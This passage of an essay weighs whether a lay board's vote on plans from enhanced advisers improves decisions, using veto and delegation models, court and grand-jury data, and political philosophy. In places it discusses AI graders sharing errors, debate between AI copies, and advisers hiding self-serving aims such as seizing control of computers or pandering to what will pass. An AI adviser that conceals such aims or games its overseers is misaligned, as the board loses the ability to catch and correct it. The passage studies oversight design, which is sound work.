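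Rival advisers from different organizations may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares automated systems that grade written answers. On 82 of 83 confident mistakes by one grader, the median verdict of three graders from other companies was the same wrong answer. Some of these may be errors in the answer key, but a board that used the three graders as a check would have found almost none of the 83.

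Requiring the rival to argue against every plan solves part of this problem. She has to look for flaws even in a plan she likes, though she still can't point out flaws she doesn't see. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate helped even though both debaters were copies of the same AI system. But the rival's objection is not itself evidence against a plan, because she has to object to every plan. Only her arguments can be evidence, and an enhanced rival could probably make a strong case against a good plan.

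Advisers with shared interests can keep quiet about a problem even when their shared training doesn't stop them from seeing it. Two advisers from the same program might both notice that a plan gives the program permanent control of the computers, but neither would gain by mentioning it. The board could pay the rival adviser for objections that later prove correct, but this would work better for engineering mistakes than for a transfer of power that both advisers welcome. To catch such a transfer, the board needs a rival whose program would lose by the plan.

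### Records that show whether the review works

A board should record how many seeded errors of each type its members find, and how often they object to plans that turn out to be sound. It needs about 100 seeded errors to estimate the share found to within 10 percentage points. At one plan a week, with 5 percent of plans seeded, that would take almost 40 years. The board could reach 100 much sooner by asking members to review short sections of old plans, some seeded with errors. The estimate would still apply only to the types of error that somebody had managed to plant.

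Elasky and colleagues suggest an audit before anyone relies on a critic. A board could give its members and a rival the same past plans, some known to be bad, and see whether the rival identifies the bad ones more accurately. It could then give the members the rival's critiques, with a few false claims added, and see whether they check the claims or just repeat them.

The outcomes of overrides are harder to record because nobody carries out a rejected plan. For each rejection, the board should note the objection, whether the advisers then found an error and withdrew the plan, and what later evidence showed. If the advisers resubmit the plan unchanged, that doesn't prove the objection wrong, since they may have knowingly accepted the risk. The board should also check whether any member had objected to approved plans that turned out badly.

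As with the bail judges, there will rarely be enough cases to assess individual members. Sorting overrides by the type of reason would be more useful. If contradictions between pages usually turn out to be real errors and general unease rarely points to one, the board can give more weight to contradictions and less to unease.

Finally, each member should write down their judgment, confidence and reasons before hearing the adviser, and again afterward. Rahman and colleagues recorded judgments and confidence at both points, and asked for written reasons at the end, so they could count harmful changes of mind as well as helpful ones. Among people with mainstream views, right answers changed to wrong ones in 23 percent of sessions with a single adviser and 9 percent of sessions with debate.

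With seeded plans, a board could use the same records to find out whether its advisers' answers lead members to drop mistaken objections or correct ones. An adviser would have to defend the planted flaw as though it were sound. If members often spot the flaw on first reading but drop the objection after hearing the defense, the board should have an engineer or a rival adviser check their original objections before it counts the final vote.

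## How the prospect of a vote changes what advisers recommend

Advisers who know that a board will vote on their plan have reason to consider what it will accept. They may drop a plan they expect the board to reject, choose one because it is easy to defend, or exaggerate a need so that the board agrees to more than it otherwise would. The break-even calculations left out these effects because they assumed that the advisers' plans were fixed. Premise 2 of the case against the vote, that a reviewer who approves a plan changes nothing, depends on the same assumption.

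### Advice from someone who wants a little more

Economists study this problem with a model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. Suppose a board is deciding what share of a budget to give a research program. The board wants the share that is best for the public, which depends on a technical fact that only the adviser knows. As far as the board can tell, every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely to be best. The adviser runs the program and always wants a share that exceeds the best one by a fixed amount, d. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the share chosen and the one it wanted, so missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1.

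If the board lets the adviser decide, every choice is too high by d, and the board's loss is d². With d = 0.1, the loss is 0.010.

The board might instead listen to her and then choose for itself. It would want to correct for her bias by subtracting 0.1 from whatever she named, but she would expect that and add 0.1, so the board would have to subtract more. Crawford and Sobel showed that an adviser in this position can't credibly give exact figures, although she can credibly make vaguer statements. With d = 0.1, the most she can credibly tell the board is whether the best share is below or above 0.3. The board then chooses the midpoint of that range, either 0.15 or 0.65. If the best share is exactly 0.3, she wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. She prefers 0.15 when the best share is lower than 0.3 and 0.65 when it is higher, so she has no reason to lie.

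When the board chooses the midpoint of a range of length ℓ, its average squared error is ℓ²/12, and the best share falls in that range with probability ℓ. The board's loss is therefore the sum of ℓ³/12 over all the ranges. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) gives the same formula and uses the model to test the honesty of AI systems. With ranges of length 0.3 and 0.7, the loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. This is three times the loss if the adviser had decided, because the board's choices, though no longer too high on average, are very imprecise.

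With d = 0.3, the adviser can't credibly tell the board anything. The board ignores her, chooses 0.5 and loses 1/12, or 0.083. It would lose 0.090 by letting her decide, so keeping control is slightly better. This fits the result in Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that someone in the board's position should let a better-informed agent decide as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the uncertainty.

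### Adding a veto

Under ratification, the board can only accept the adviser's proposal or leave the program with its present share, say 0.3. Dessein found that keeping such a veto usually makes the principal, here the board, worse off than delegating completely, unless its conflict of interest with the adviser is extreme.

Suppose d = 0.1 and the best share is 0.32. The adviser wants 0.42. If she proposed it honestly, the board would work out that the best share was 0.32 and would rather keep 0.3. So she asks for 0.5, which is also what she asks for when the best share is 0.45. The board can't tell the two situations apart, and it accepts because 0.5 is reasonable on average. The share ends up 0.18 too high, whereas under full delegation it would have been 0.10 too high.

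The veto helps in other cases. If the best share is 0.25, the adviser would like 0.35 but can't get it, so she settles for the present 0.3. Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, compared these gains and losses across every equilibrium, meaning every pattern of proposing and voting in which neither side could gain by acting differently. In the most informative equilibrium, the board loses (4/3)d³ more than under full delegation if the present share is between d and 1 − 3d. With d = 0.1, its total loss is about 0.0113. In another equilibrium the loss is exactly 0.010, the same as under full delegation.

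A veto does much better when the adviser's bias is large. With d = 0.3, in one equilibrium she leaves the share at 0.3 if the best share is below 0.2 and otherwise asks for 0.7, which the board accepts. The board's loss is about 0.059, lower than if it delegated or kept full control. The board can't respond to her request by choosing a share in between, so she has less reason to distort it.

| Arrangement | Board's loss when d = 0.1 | Board's loss when d = 0.3 |
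|---|---|---|
| Adviser decides | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Board listens, then decides | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Veto, with a share of 0.3 after a rejection | 0.0113 | 0.059 |
| Veto, with a share of 1 − d after a rejection | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

### Why economists disagree about the veto

The last row of the table comes from Mylovanov's *Veto-Based Delegation* (2004), which lets the principal choose in advance what happens after a rejection. With d = 0.1, the board should arrange for the program to get 0.9 of the budget if it rejects a proposal. Although 0.9 is usually far too much, this arrangement gives the adviser no reason to exaggerate. If she asks for 0.42, the board knows that the best share is 0.32, but it accepts because rejecting would give the program 0.9. The board rejects only proposals above 0.9, so the veto works as a cap, and the adviser can be frank about everything below it. Mylovanov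 shows that in this setting no other arrangement would serve the board better, unless it could pay the adviser according to what she proposed.

A board that leaves things as they are after a rejection has given up this option. It could get the same result without voting, though, by letting the adviser set any share up to 0.9. Mylovanov acknowledges that such limits work equally well, but thinks the veto is simpler because the principal only has to specify one default rather than everything the agent may do.

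Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Dessein without changing the default. In his model, an agent who is free to choose would carry out some low-quality projects. If a veto makes him drop these projects, and they are common enough, then a veto is better than delegation however small the conflict.

Lubensky and Schmidbauer trace the disagreement between Marino and Dessein to how likely the different situations are. Other economists had attributed it to different assumptions about the default. In the budget example, the veto helps when the best share is between 0.2 and 0.3, because the adviser then settles for the present 0.3. If every share is equally likely to be best, the best share falls in that range one time in ten, and the veto does slightly more harm than good. If it fell there more than one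 time in four, and the other shares remained equally likely among themselves, the veto would beat full delegation even with d = 0.1.

Whether a board should follow Dessein or Marino therefore depends on what its advisers would do without a veto. If nearly all their projects are worth doing, just on a somewhat smaller scale than they want, a veto mostly encourages them to exaggerate. It is more useful if many of their projects shouldn't happen at all. Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, find that some form of veto is best when the principal dislikes risk more than the agent does, provided that the agent wants the same thing whatever the facts are.

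All of these models concern value divergence, since the adviser always knows her own interests and, in the budget example, the best share too. They don't show how a vote affects gross errors.

### Plans with no middle ground

The budget example also depends on the adviser being able to ask for a little more. But a board often has to approve or reject a plan of fixed size. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) study this case in *Accept or Reject?* and find that if the principal has no independent information and the adviser's bias is small, the principal gets the same result by keeping the final decision as by delegating it.

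Suppose that half of all projects are good, that the board gains 1 from a good project and loses 1 from a bad one, and that the adviser gains 2 from a good one and loses 1 from a bad one. The board wants to approve any project that is more likely good than bad, but the adviser recommends any project with at least a one-in-three chance of being good. If she has one kind of evidence that Garfagnini and colleagues use, she recommends 89 percent of good projects and 44 percent of bad ones. The board would like her to be stricter, but two-thirds of the projects she recommends are good, so it does best by approving all of them, and its vote changes nothing.

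If the board expects most projects to be bad and the adviser's bias is very large, it does best by rejecting everything, and the threat of rejection doesn't make her stricter. She might offer to recommend only excellent projects, but the board couldn't check, and once it started approving her recommendations she would go back to recommending poor ones. In this model, a veto can discipline an adviser only if the board has information of its own.

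When the principal has her own evidence, Garfagnini and colleagues find that she does best to hear the adviser's recommendation and then weigh it together with what she knows. She does worse if they vote separately and both must say yes. The adviser's vote then matters only if the principal also votes yes, so he can be less careful. A vote may therefore lower the quality of the recommendations that reach a board if advisers rely on the board to catch their mistakes.

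### Recommending what will pass

*Pandering* means recommending what will be approved instead of what the adviser thinks best. An adviser can do this even if she ranks every plan as the board does. Yeon-Koo Che, Wouter Dessein and Navin Kartik showed this in 2013, in a model where the adviser knows how good each project is but cares less than the principal does about giving up the status quo.

Suppose an adviser thinks that a strange plan is worth 10, a familiar one is worth 8, and doing nothing is worth 0. If she expects the board to approve the strange plan half the time and the familiar one 90 percent of the time, recommending the strange plan is worth 5 to her and recommending the familiar one is worth 7.2, so she recommends the familiar one. If the board also thinks that doing nothing is worth 0, her pandering makes the board better off too, given how it votes. The board misses out on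 the better plan because it is reluctant to approve anything strange. That reluctance may still be reasonable, because the board values the status quo more than she does and can't tell whether this plan is worth the change.

Chiba and Leong (2023), in *Countervailing Conflicts of Interest in Delegation Games*, add a difference in tastes. In their example, a city council can build a bridge, a pool or nothing. Suppose a successful bridge is worth 1 to the council and a successful pool is worth 0.6. Only one of the two would succeed, each is equally likely to be that one, and the adviser's evidence points to the right one 70 percent of the time. After she recommends a project, the council learns its cost and approves it if the cost is less than the expected benefit. The adviser pays none of the cost.

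If the council trusts its adviser, it expects a benefit of 0.7 from a recommended bridge and 0.42 from a recommended pool. In the model, the chance of approval is proportional to that expected benefit, so the council approves pools less often. Suppose the adviser shares the council's tastes and her evidence favors the pool. Her own expected benefit from a recommendation is proportional to the council's estimate times the chance of success times the value of success. That is 0.42 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.18, for the pool and 0.7 × 0.3 × 1, or 0.21, for the bridge. She therefore does better by recommending a bridge that she thinks will probably fail, even though she and the council would both rather have the pool.

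The council therefore can't trust her completely. In the mixed equilibrium, she recommends the bridge about 39 percent of the time when her evidence favors the pool. The council discounts her bridge recommendations accordingly, and its net benefit is about 12 percent lower than with honest advice.

An adviser who valued the pool as highly as the bridge would get 0.42 × 0.7 × 1, or 0.29, from recommending the pool, so she would be honest. Her liking for pools offsets the temptation to pander, and the council does better with her than with the adviser who shares its tastes. Chiba and Leong conclude that the principal's welfare doesn't always fall as the adviser's bias increases. A board choosing among advisers can't assume that the one with values closest to its own will be the most honest.

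In this example, an adviser with better judgment has less reason to pander. If she shares the council's tastes and is right more than about 74 percent of the time, she recommends honestly, because the project she thinks is wrong is too likely to fail. But this result holds only because the wrong project is worthless. In the model of Che and his coauthors, the adviser already knows everything and still panders, because the project that is easier to get approved is still worth having. Enhanced advisers may often be in that position, and they would probably also be very good at predicting how a board would vote.

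If a board promises in advance to adopt whichever plan on a list its adviser recommends, she has no reason to favor the one most likely to pass. But the board gives up its power to reject them all, so it should make this promise only if it is confident that every plan on the list is better than doing nothing.

### Reasons that laypeople will accept

An adviser may also have to give reasons for a recommendation. Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* that this can make experts worse at their work. He starts from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's complaint that people who must explain themselves in public often hide their real reasons and invent others. Nguyen thinks the more serious danger is that they will stop acting on the reasons they would otherwise hide.

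His argument runs as follows.

1. Experts often have reasons that only other experts can understand or assess.
2. If they must justify their decisions to the public, they need reasons that the public will accept.
3. They will therefore be under pressure to do only what they can justify in those terms.
4. Some of the best decisions can't be justified in those terms, so experts will make worse decisions.

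Suppose an enhanced adviser distrusts a design because its test results resemble a pattern she has seen in dozens of failed experiments. She can't describe the pattern in terms the board understands, but she can easily show that a second design scores higher on a standard test. She might recommend the second design and cite its score, although she privately prefers a third, so the board would get a worse plan with a clear and truthful explanation.

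This loss wouldn't appear in the board's records. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 good plans the advisers would have chosen depend on reasons the board can't follow. The advisers replace these with plans that are easier to explain but worth 20 percent less, which loses as much value as rejecting 60 good plans. The board might still approve every replacement, and would then conclude that it hardly ever blocked a good plan.

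Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption and bias, and he doesn't oppose all explanation by experts. He describes a conflict between two needs, since people depend on expert skill and also have reason to fear its abuse. Having to explain a plan may also help an adviser notice a weak step in it, although Nguyen's argument isn't about such cases.

How much the argument applies to a board depends on what the board wants explained. If members vote against whatever they don't understand, step 2 is true of their advisers. If they demanded explanations only for value judgments, advisers would face less pressure on their technical judgment, but a dishonest adviser could more easily pass off a value judgment as technical instinct.

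### Plans that nobody proposes

The same anticipation means that a veto can stop bad plans without being used. An adviser may consider a plan that would leave her program in control of the computers, but never write it down because she expects the board to object.

Whether the threat of rejection deters the adviser depends on what she stands to lose. Suppose she gains g if a self-serving plan passes and loses k in trust or position if the board rejects it. If the board rejects a share h of such plans, her expected gain from submitting one is (1 − h)g − hk. With h at 30 percent, the threat deters her only if k is more than about 2.3 times g. With h at 5 percent, which may be realistic for well-hidden aims, k has to be more than 19 times g. If she loses nothing when a plan is rejected, she has no reason to hold back, because rejection just leaves things as they are.

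The threat of rejection also has to be greater for bad plans than for good ones. A board that rejected a tenth of all plans at random wouldn't deter self-serving plans, because they would be as likely to pass as any others. A vote also can't deter an adviser from a gross error she doesn't know she has made. It may make her check her work more carefully to avoid embarrassment, or less carefully because someone else will look at it.

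Deterrence can greatly change the break-even calculation. Suppose that without a vote the advisers would carry out 1,000 plans, 50 of them bad. With a vote, they drop 30 of the bad ones before submitting the rest. A board that rejects 30 percent of bad plans and 10 percent of good ones then stops 6 of the remaining 20 bad plans and 95 of the 950 good ones. If we count only these rejections, the vote is worthwhile only if a bad plan does more than about 16 times as much harm as a good plan does good. If we also count the 30 dropped plans, the threshold falls to about 2.6 times.

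The prospect of a vote can also discourage good plans. If the advisers also drop 50 good plans that would be hard to defend, the board rejects 90 of the remaining 900, so the vote eliminates 140 good plans in total and the ratio rises to 3.9. Anyone who counts the bad plans the veto discouraged as a benefit must also count the good ones as a loss.

### Bodies that almost always approve

Several institutions give people with less expertise a power they rarely use. In Australia, Canada and New Zealand, the law has allowed elected governments to override the central bank, which sets interest rates. An Australian government that does so must give Parliament its reasons, together with the bank's own statement. Canada adopted its version in 1967, a few years after a public quarrel that ended with the resignation of the bank's governor. It requires the finance minister to issue a public, written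 directive that is specific and limited in time. New Zealand's 1989 law let the government give the bank a different economic objective for up to twelve months at a time, also by published order.

No government is known to have used any of these powers. The central banks may have adjusted their decisions to what governments would tolerate, or governments may have found those decisions acceptable anyway. Governments may also have been deterred by having to defend an override in public, and by the risk that a governor might resign or investors might lose confidence. Governments also appoint governors and set or agree on inflation targets, which settles some disagreements before they reach an override. A 2023 review recommended abolishing Australia's power, but Parliament kept a version of it.

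These powers are stronger than a veto, because the government can impose its own policy. A central bank that ignored the government's wishes could lose more than an adviser whose plan a board rejects, so the comparison probably overstates how much a veto alone would deter an adviser.

Lay judges in Germany decide both guilt and punishment alongside professional judges. Gerhard Casper and Hans Zeisel, who studied these mixed courts in the early 1970s, found that disagreement by the lay judges changed the verdict in about 1.4 percent of cases and the sentence in about 6 percent. In a court with one professional and two lay judges, the lay judges can outvote the professional, so a lack of formal power doesn't explain the low figures.

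Most cases may have been clear. But the professional judge knows the law and the case file, and the judges deliberate together, so lay judges may give up objections before anyone counts them. Professional judges may also have moderated their proposals because they knew what their colleagues would resist. The difference between verdicts and sentences fits Christiano's view that laypeople have more to contribute on questions of value, since a sentence depends partly on how much punishment people think a crime deserves. The difference could also arise because months in prison are easier to bargain over than guilt.

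American grand juries resemble ratification more closely. Federal prosecutors generally need one to approve a serious charge. A grand jury has 16 to 23 members of the public, who usually hear only the prosecution's side. At least 12 must agree that there is probable cause to think the suspect committed the crime. In 2010, federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases, and grand juries refused to indict in 11. Many of the 162,000 cases never went before a grand jury, but refusals were still extremely rare. Critics often took figures like these as proof that grand juries approve whatever prosecutors want.

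In 2025, grand juries in some cities suddenly began refusing to indict more often. Those in Los Angeles and Washington turned down several cases arising from protests and a surge in federal law enforcement. Three grand juries in Washington refused to indict a woman accused of assaulting an FBI agent, and another refused to indict a man who had thrown a sandwich at a federal officer. Prosecutors then charged both with misdemeanors, which don't require a grand jury, and trial juries acquitted them. In December, two grand juries declined to revive charges against Letitia James, the attorney general of New York, after a judge had dismissed the first indictment. In February 2026, a Washington grand jury refused to indict six Democratic members of Congress over a video telling troops they could refuse illegal orders.

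Grand jurors evidently could refuse to indict. Their earlier record is consistent with prosecutors having dropped most of the cases that jurors would have rejected. But the refusals don't show whether jurors thought the evidence was weak or disapproved of what the prosecutors were trying to do. The first would be like a lay board catching a gross error by its advisers, and the second like the board catching a difference between its values and theirs. The acquittals suggest that some of the cases were weak, although trial jurors in the same city may have shared the grand jurors' opinions.

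The prosecutors' response also matters for the design of a board. They took the same case to new jurors, and when that failed they used a procedure that needed no approval. If advisers could resubmit a plan to new panels until one approved it, or split it into parts too small to need a vote, a rejection would barely hinder them, so the threat of one would have little effect on what they recommend.

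### What a low rejection rate can show

The share of plans a board rejects is p·h + (1 − p)·f. A board that rejects one plan in 1,000 blocks at most one plan per thousand, whether bad or good. When the rejection rate is very low, the rejections themselves therefore do little good and block few good plans. Any larger effect, good or bad, must come from changes in what the advisers propose.

A board that rejects one plan in 1,000 could be in any of several very different situations. It might have received one bad plan and caught it, or received 50 and caught only one. Or its advisers might have written 50 bad plans without a vote, but held back all but one because the board would be voting. Planting flaws in some plans can help distinguish an alert board from an inattentive one, but it doesn't show how advisers would behave without a vote.

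A board could test how its vote affects advisers by comparing decisions that need its approval with similar ones that don't. It might choose half of its minor decisions at random and tell the advisers, before they start work, that their recommendations on those will take effect automatically. If the recommendations in that half are more self-serving, the vote is deterring self-serving advice. If they are stranger but turn out better, the vote is causing the advisers to pander. The advisers would have to believe that nobody was evaluating their recommendations in that half, or they would behave equally well in both.

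Such a comparison would need about 460 decisions in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in bad recommendations from 5 to 2 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false positive. At one decision a week, that would take almost 18 years. The board could collect minor decisions much faster, but advisers may behave differently when the stakes are small. And a board couldn't safely leave major plans unchecked just to measure the value of its veto.

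## Reasons for ratification that do not depend on better decisions

Suppose a board's vote never improves a decision, because the members catch no bad plans and the advisers would propose the same plans without a vote. People might still want to keep the vote because they think nobody should settle important matters for them without asking.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose argument about politics Zagzebski adapted to belief, offers little support for that thought. In *The Problem of Authority*, he argues that subjecting one person's will to another's can be justified only if the authority serves the people who obey it.

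*The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) sets out three conditions under which, according to Raz, an authority's orders give a person a duty to obey. She must act better, judged by the reasons that already apply to her, if she intends to follow the authority than if she doesn't. Getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for herself. And the orders must come from the authority's own attempt to weigh the reasons she already has.

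If enhanced advisers' recommendations took effect without a vote, the advisers would in practice decide for everyone. They could easily meet the first condition on technical questions, and they would meet the third if they were trying to serve the public rather than their own program. None of the conditions requires them to ask anyone. According to Kirby, Raz thinks consent can be enough to justify an authority that falls just short of the conditions, but generally not one that fails them.

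Raz's second condition protects some choices because he values people's part in creating their own lives. On his view, a person may do better to choose her own career badly than to have someone else choose it well. But a board member who votes on an AI system is mostly shaping other people's lives, so this reason gives her little claim to decide.

Raz also wrote in 2006 that people under an authority must be able to know it is legitimate. Kirby finds Raz's work inconsistent on whether they must believe it is. If they must, someone who obeys still relies on her own judgment about whom to obey. If they needn't, a government with true beliefs about the good life could have authority over citizens who reject those beliefs. On either reading, people need good evidence about the advisers. Published tests and records could provide it without a vote on every plan.

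### What makes the expert boss

*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's first condition doesn't capture when a democratic government has legitimate authority. The philosopher David Estlund entirely rejects the inference from knowing better to having the right to rule. He called it the *expert/boss fallacy* in a 2006 debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound with the economist Bryan Caplan, who had argued that voters hold systematically biased beliefs about economics. Someone who reasons "I'm right about what the law should be, therefore I should rule" may be right about the law, but hasn't explained why that gives him the right to rule.

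The missing premise might be that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. Estlund finds this implausible. On that premise, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding whether they were correct, and if they were powerful enough, only they would have to decide. He proposes instead that expertise justifies authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable from a wide range of views that are neither crazy nor vicious, even though many of those views are mistaken. In later work, he calls these *qualified* views.

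A citizen might suspect that an enhancement program favors people with a certain temperament, or brings them up to share its outlook, and that this harms their moral judgment more than intelligence helps it. Estlund makes the same point about educated voters. Researchers can correct for the biases they know about, such as race or class, but others may remain. If the citizen's suspicion is reasonable, even if it is wrong, the advisers can't justify their authority over her by their superior judgment.

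Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound) that "because I know best" seems a much better reason for being boss than "because there are more of us". He suspected that Estlund came close to defining reasonable views as popular ones. He considered the average American's views on economics at least moderately crazy and vicious, and he asked how wrong a majority could be before Estlund would call it too unreasonable to rule.

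Caplan's question becomes harder to answer as the advisers improve, because they might see nearly everyone's opinions about AI the way he sees the public's opinions about trade. But if the advisers decided which views were reasonable, the requirement would not protect anyone from them.

The requirement also applies to the board. Its twelve members can block a plan that affects everyone, which other citizens can't do, and neither being ordinary nor being brilliant entitles them to that power. If citizens elected the members or drew them by lot, everyone would at least have had the same chance to choose them or to serve. If the program appointed them, their approval would do little to reassure anyone who already distrusted it.

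In *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that Estlund's reply does not block every argument for rule by experts. His own, more modest reason for doubting that greater expertise always warrants authority is that different procedures may make different options available. Suppose people share more information with the advisers when they know a lay board will vote, and this makes plans worth 10 and 8 possible. The board rejects the better plan and approves the one worth 8. Without a vote, the advisers would choose the best plan available, but it would be worth only 6. This argument still defends the vote by its results, although the voters' judgment contributes nothing to them.

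### An expert whom everyone can identify

In *Authority and Expertise* (2016), Viehoff accepts that some people judge political questions better than others, and he doesn't rely on Estlund's requirement. He starts from a view much like Raz's, that obeying an expert makes sense because it compensates for one's own unreliability. Obedience can't compensate for that unreliability if finding the right expert is as hard as answering the original question.

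Suppose a citizen is right about 70 percent of questions on his own, a real expert about 90 percent, and an impostor about 30 percent. If he defers to the real expert with probability q and to the impostor otherwise, he will be right with probability 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q), which is more than 0.7 only if q is more than two-thirds. Viehoff concludes that an expert has authority over someone only if that person can identify her reliably enough to gain from obeying. The citizen only has to be able to identify her, whether or not he actually does.

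Political authority also has to be general. A system of property or defense works only if most people follow the same rules, so most of them must have reason to obey the same expert. That expert has to know about morality as well as facts, because laws settle what people must do all things considered. As McGrath noted, people have to judge moral experts by their own moral views. Viehoff argues that if half the public can reliably identify one adviser and the other half another, neither adviser has authority over the whole community. People may agree more easily about traits such as lack of bias, but too many candidates have those traits for people to pick out one expert by them.

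People could instead obey someone without knowing why it is useful, as young children obey their parents. They might follow anyone with a certificate of enhancement, and would benefit as long as certified people judged better. Viehoff objects that power attracts people who seek the certificate without having better judgment. Citizens who didn't know what the certificate was meant to show couldn't tell when to stop trusting it, and the certificate holders would have little reason to warn them.

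Viehoff's argument leaves some authority to technical experts. If a doctor on a plane tells a passenger how to resuscitate someone, the passenger has a duty to follow the instructions because he already has a duty to help. Viehoff also allows that a government's chief scientist may have authority over people whom a democratic decision has required to limit the spread of disease. Enhanced advisers could likewise have authority over how to achieve an aim the public had already chosen, which is the division of labor Christiano defends. On Viehoff's view, they would not normally have authority over which risks everyone should accept.

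None of this shows that a lay board should vote on each plan. Viehoff distinguishes the duty to obey experts from the reasons for putting experts in positions that already have authority. An elected government could create an office with limited powers, appoint enhanced advisers to it and let them act without further approval. The public would benefit from the advisers' better judgment even if most people couldn't recognize it.

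### Whether a wider gap would change the verdict

Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, asks how much better the experts would have to be before equal political power stopped mattering. He thinks democracy still leaves people under other people's power, because everyone is subject to laws that others have made, but that it provides *symmetrical subjection*, in which any two people have the same legal power over each other.

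Estlund compares a possible right against asymmetrical subjection to the right against paternalism, which is the right not to have others interfere with your choices to save you from mistakes. The right against paternalism has exceptions. Parents may overrule young children because the children would otherwise make serious mistakes, most of which interference would prevent. Most people also accept that children shouldn't vote. If a gap in competence justifies both exceptions, a large enough gap might justify giving experts more power than other adults.

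Estlund doubts that a large gap in competence is enough to justify overruling someone. A brilliant person has no right to take over a competent person's affairs just because she would manage them better. The person she overrules must also fall below some threshold of competence. Enhancement would widen the gap without making anyone else less able, so ordinary adults would remain above the threshold if it stayed where it is now.

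But a right to vote may be easier to override than a right to run one's own life, because voters impose their decisions on others. Estlund leaves the question open. He also challenges his own acceptability requirement in the same way, asking why satisfying every qualified view should matter so much if it means giving up far better and more just decisions. He suspects that an appeal to equality won't be enough unless democratic decisions are also reasonably good. On that view, anyone defending a lay vote has to consider what would be lost because of it. If a board rejects a tenth of good plans and prevents no harm, the right to be asked has to be worth at least as much as what the rejected plans would have achieved.

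Ratification wouldn't make power symmetrical either. The advisers alone can propose plans, the board alone can reject them, and everyone else can do neither. But the advisers can't bind people without the agreement of someone outside their program, which reduces their advantage. The case for asking people first is weaker for an experiment inside the advisers' own laboratory than for a plan that everyone would have to live under. Estlund draws a similar distinction between a vote on street names, which gives nobody much power over anyone, and a vote on speed limits, which leads to laws that the state enforces.

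### When the surroundings change

The philosopher Daniel Wikler challenges the assumption that the threshold stays fixed. *Future Incompetence* (Hanson 2009) quotes a passage in which Wikler describes people with mild intellectual disabilities who manage well on certain farms but not in a city. The majority has arranged the city to suit itself, and then restricts these people's rights to protect them from its dangers. Wikler asks whether people with enhanced minds could rightly do the same to everyone else, presumably with humanitarian motives, and concludes that they could. Hanson asks whether those who now favor ruling others for their own good would accept the same treatment from people with far better minds.

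*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* considers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on a protective motive. Adults are entitled to run political institutions that are too complex for children to take part in, so superenhanced beings might be entitled to introduce institutions that are too complex for ordinary adults.

In *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023), Michael Gentzel replies to Wikler that under classical liberalism, competent people may restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but enhanced people may not restrict the liberties of cognitively normal people. This fits Estlund's doubt that a gap alone is enough. A person who can hold a job, sign a contract and raise children can still do so when other people are more intelligent.

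Wikler could answer that an ordinary person might not be able to manage if the cleverer neighbors redesigned jobs and contracts to suit themselves. Gentzel's reply therefore seems strongest while ordinary people can still manage. It also supports people's control over their own lives more clearly than it supports giving them a vote on plans for everyone.

Wikler imagines an enhanced majority, whereas a lay board would advise on behalf of an unenhanced majority that still runs its own institutions. The advisers' plans could change that, for example by replacing a country's courts with a faster system that only enhanced people could operate. Every case might turn out better, but ordinary citizens would be incompetent in their own courts, and the advisers could later cite that as a reason to end the vote. A board that wanted to protect its successors' standing would have to consider what each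 plan would leave people unable to do for themselves.

### Consent

A surgeon knows far more than her patient but still has to ask before operating. If she removes a mole without permission, she wrongs him even if it would later have become cancerous. He can give permission without knowing how to close an artery, as long as he knows what the operation is for, what might go wrong and what else he could do, and is free to refuse.

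This shows that permission can matter whether or not it improves the result, and that people can consent to things they couldn't do or fully understand. Board members can accept a 1 percent chance of a thousand deaths without following the calculation behind the figure. But they haven't accepted a discount rate that nobody pointed out to them, just as the patient hasn't agreed to a second operation mentioned only in a technical appendix. If the vote is meant to give consent, the advisers have to state such choices in terms the members can understand.

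The comparison is much weaker on the question of who consents, because the patient decides about his own body while the board decides for people who may never have heard of it. Even if the whole public voted and 60 percent approved a plan, the other 40 percent would not have consented. A vote can give people an equal say in what happens to them, which is a kind of authorization, but it can't replace each person's agreement. If a plan affects only volunteers, such as people testing a brain implant, the advisers should ask each of them rather than rely on a board's approval.

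### Accountability

People also want someone to answer for a plan that harms them. According to Cato Unbound's summary of his reply to Caplan in their 2006 debate, the philosopher Loren Lomasky argued that even voters too ignorant to control their representatives can "throw the rascals out", and that this is good enough. A board that could dismiss its advisers would have a similar power, even if it did not approve each plan.

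Dismissing the advisers comes too late if their plan does permanent damage. They have to justify such a plan in advance, and a vote gives people a fixed occasion to demand an explanation. If the advisers must publish the plan, its expected risks and the rejected alternatives before the vote, critics can later hold them to what they published.

A public hearing without a vote could produce the same documents. The vote adds a named board that must approve the plan, but this can make it less clear who is responsible. After a failure, the advisers can cite the board's approval, and the board can cite the advisers' assurance that the plan was safe.

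### Keeping lay competence alive

Regular review might also keep a group of people able to read a plan, question an adviser and explain a decision to the public. Society would need them if the advisers died, quarreled or proved untrustworthy. Lackey's worry about people who rely on an authority for years and then lose it also applies to institutions.

Ratification can give members practice in judging plans, but this reason supports reviewing more than voting. Members learn nothing from a veto if they approve plans without reading them, and a training group with no power could practice on old plans. The vote helps only by giving members a reason to take the work seriously, and they may lose that reason once they notice that they never change anything. The benefit also depends on better decisions later, when members may have to judge plans without the advisers, so anyone who is sure this will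 never happen has no reason to want the practice.

### Ending the arrangement

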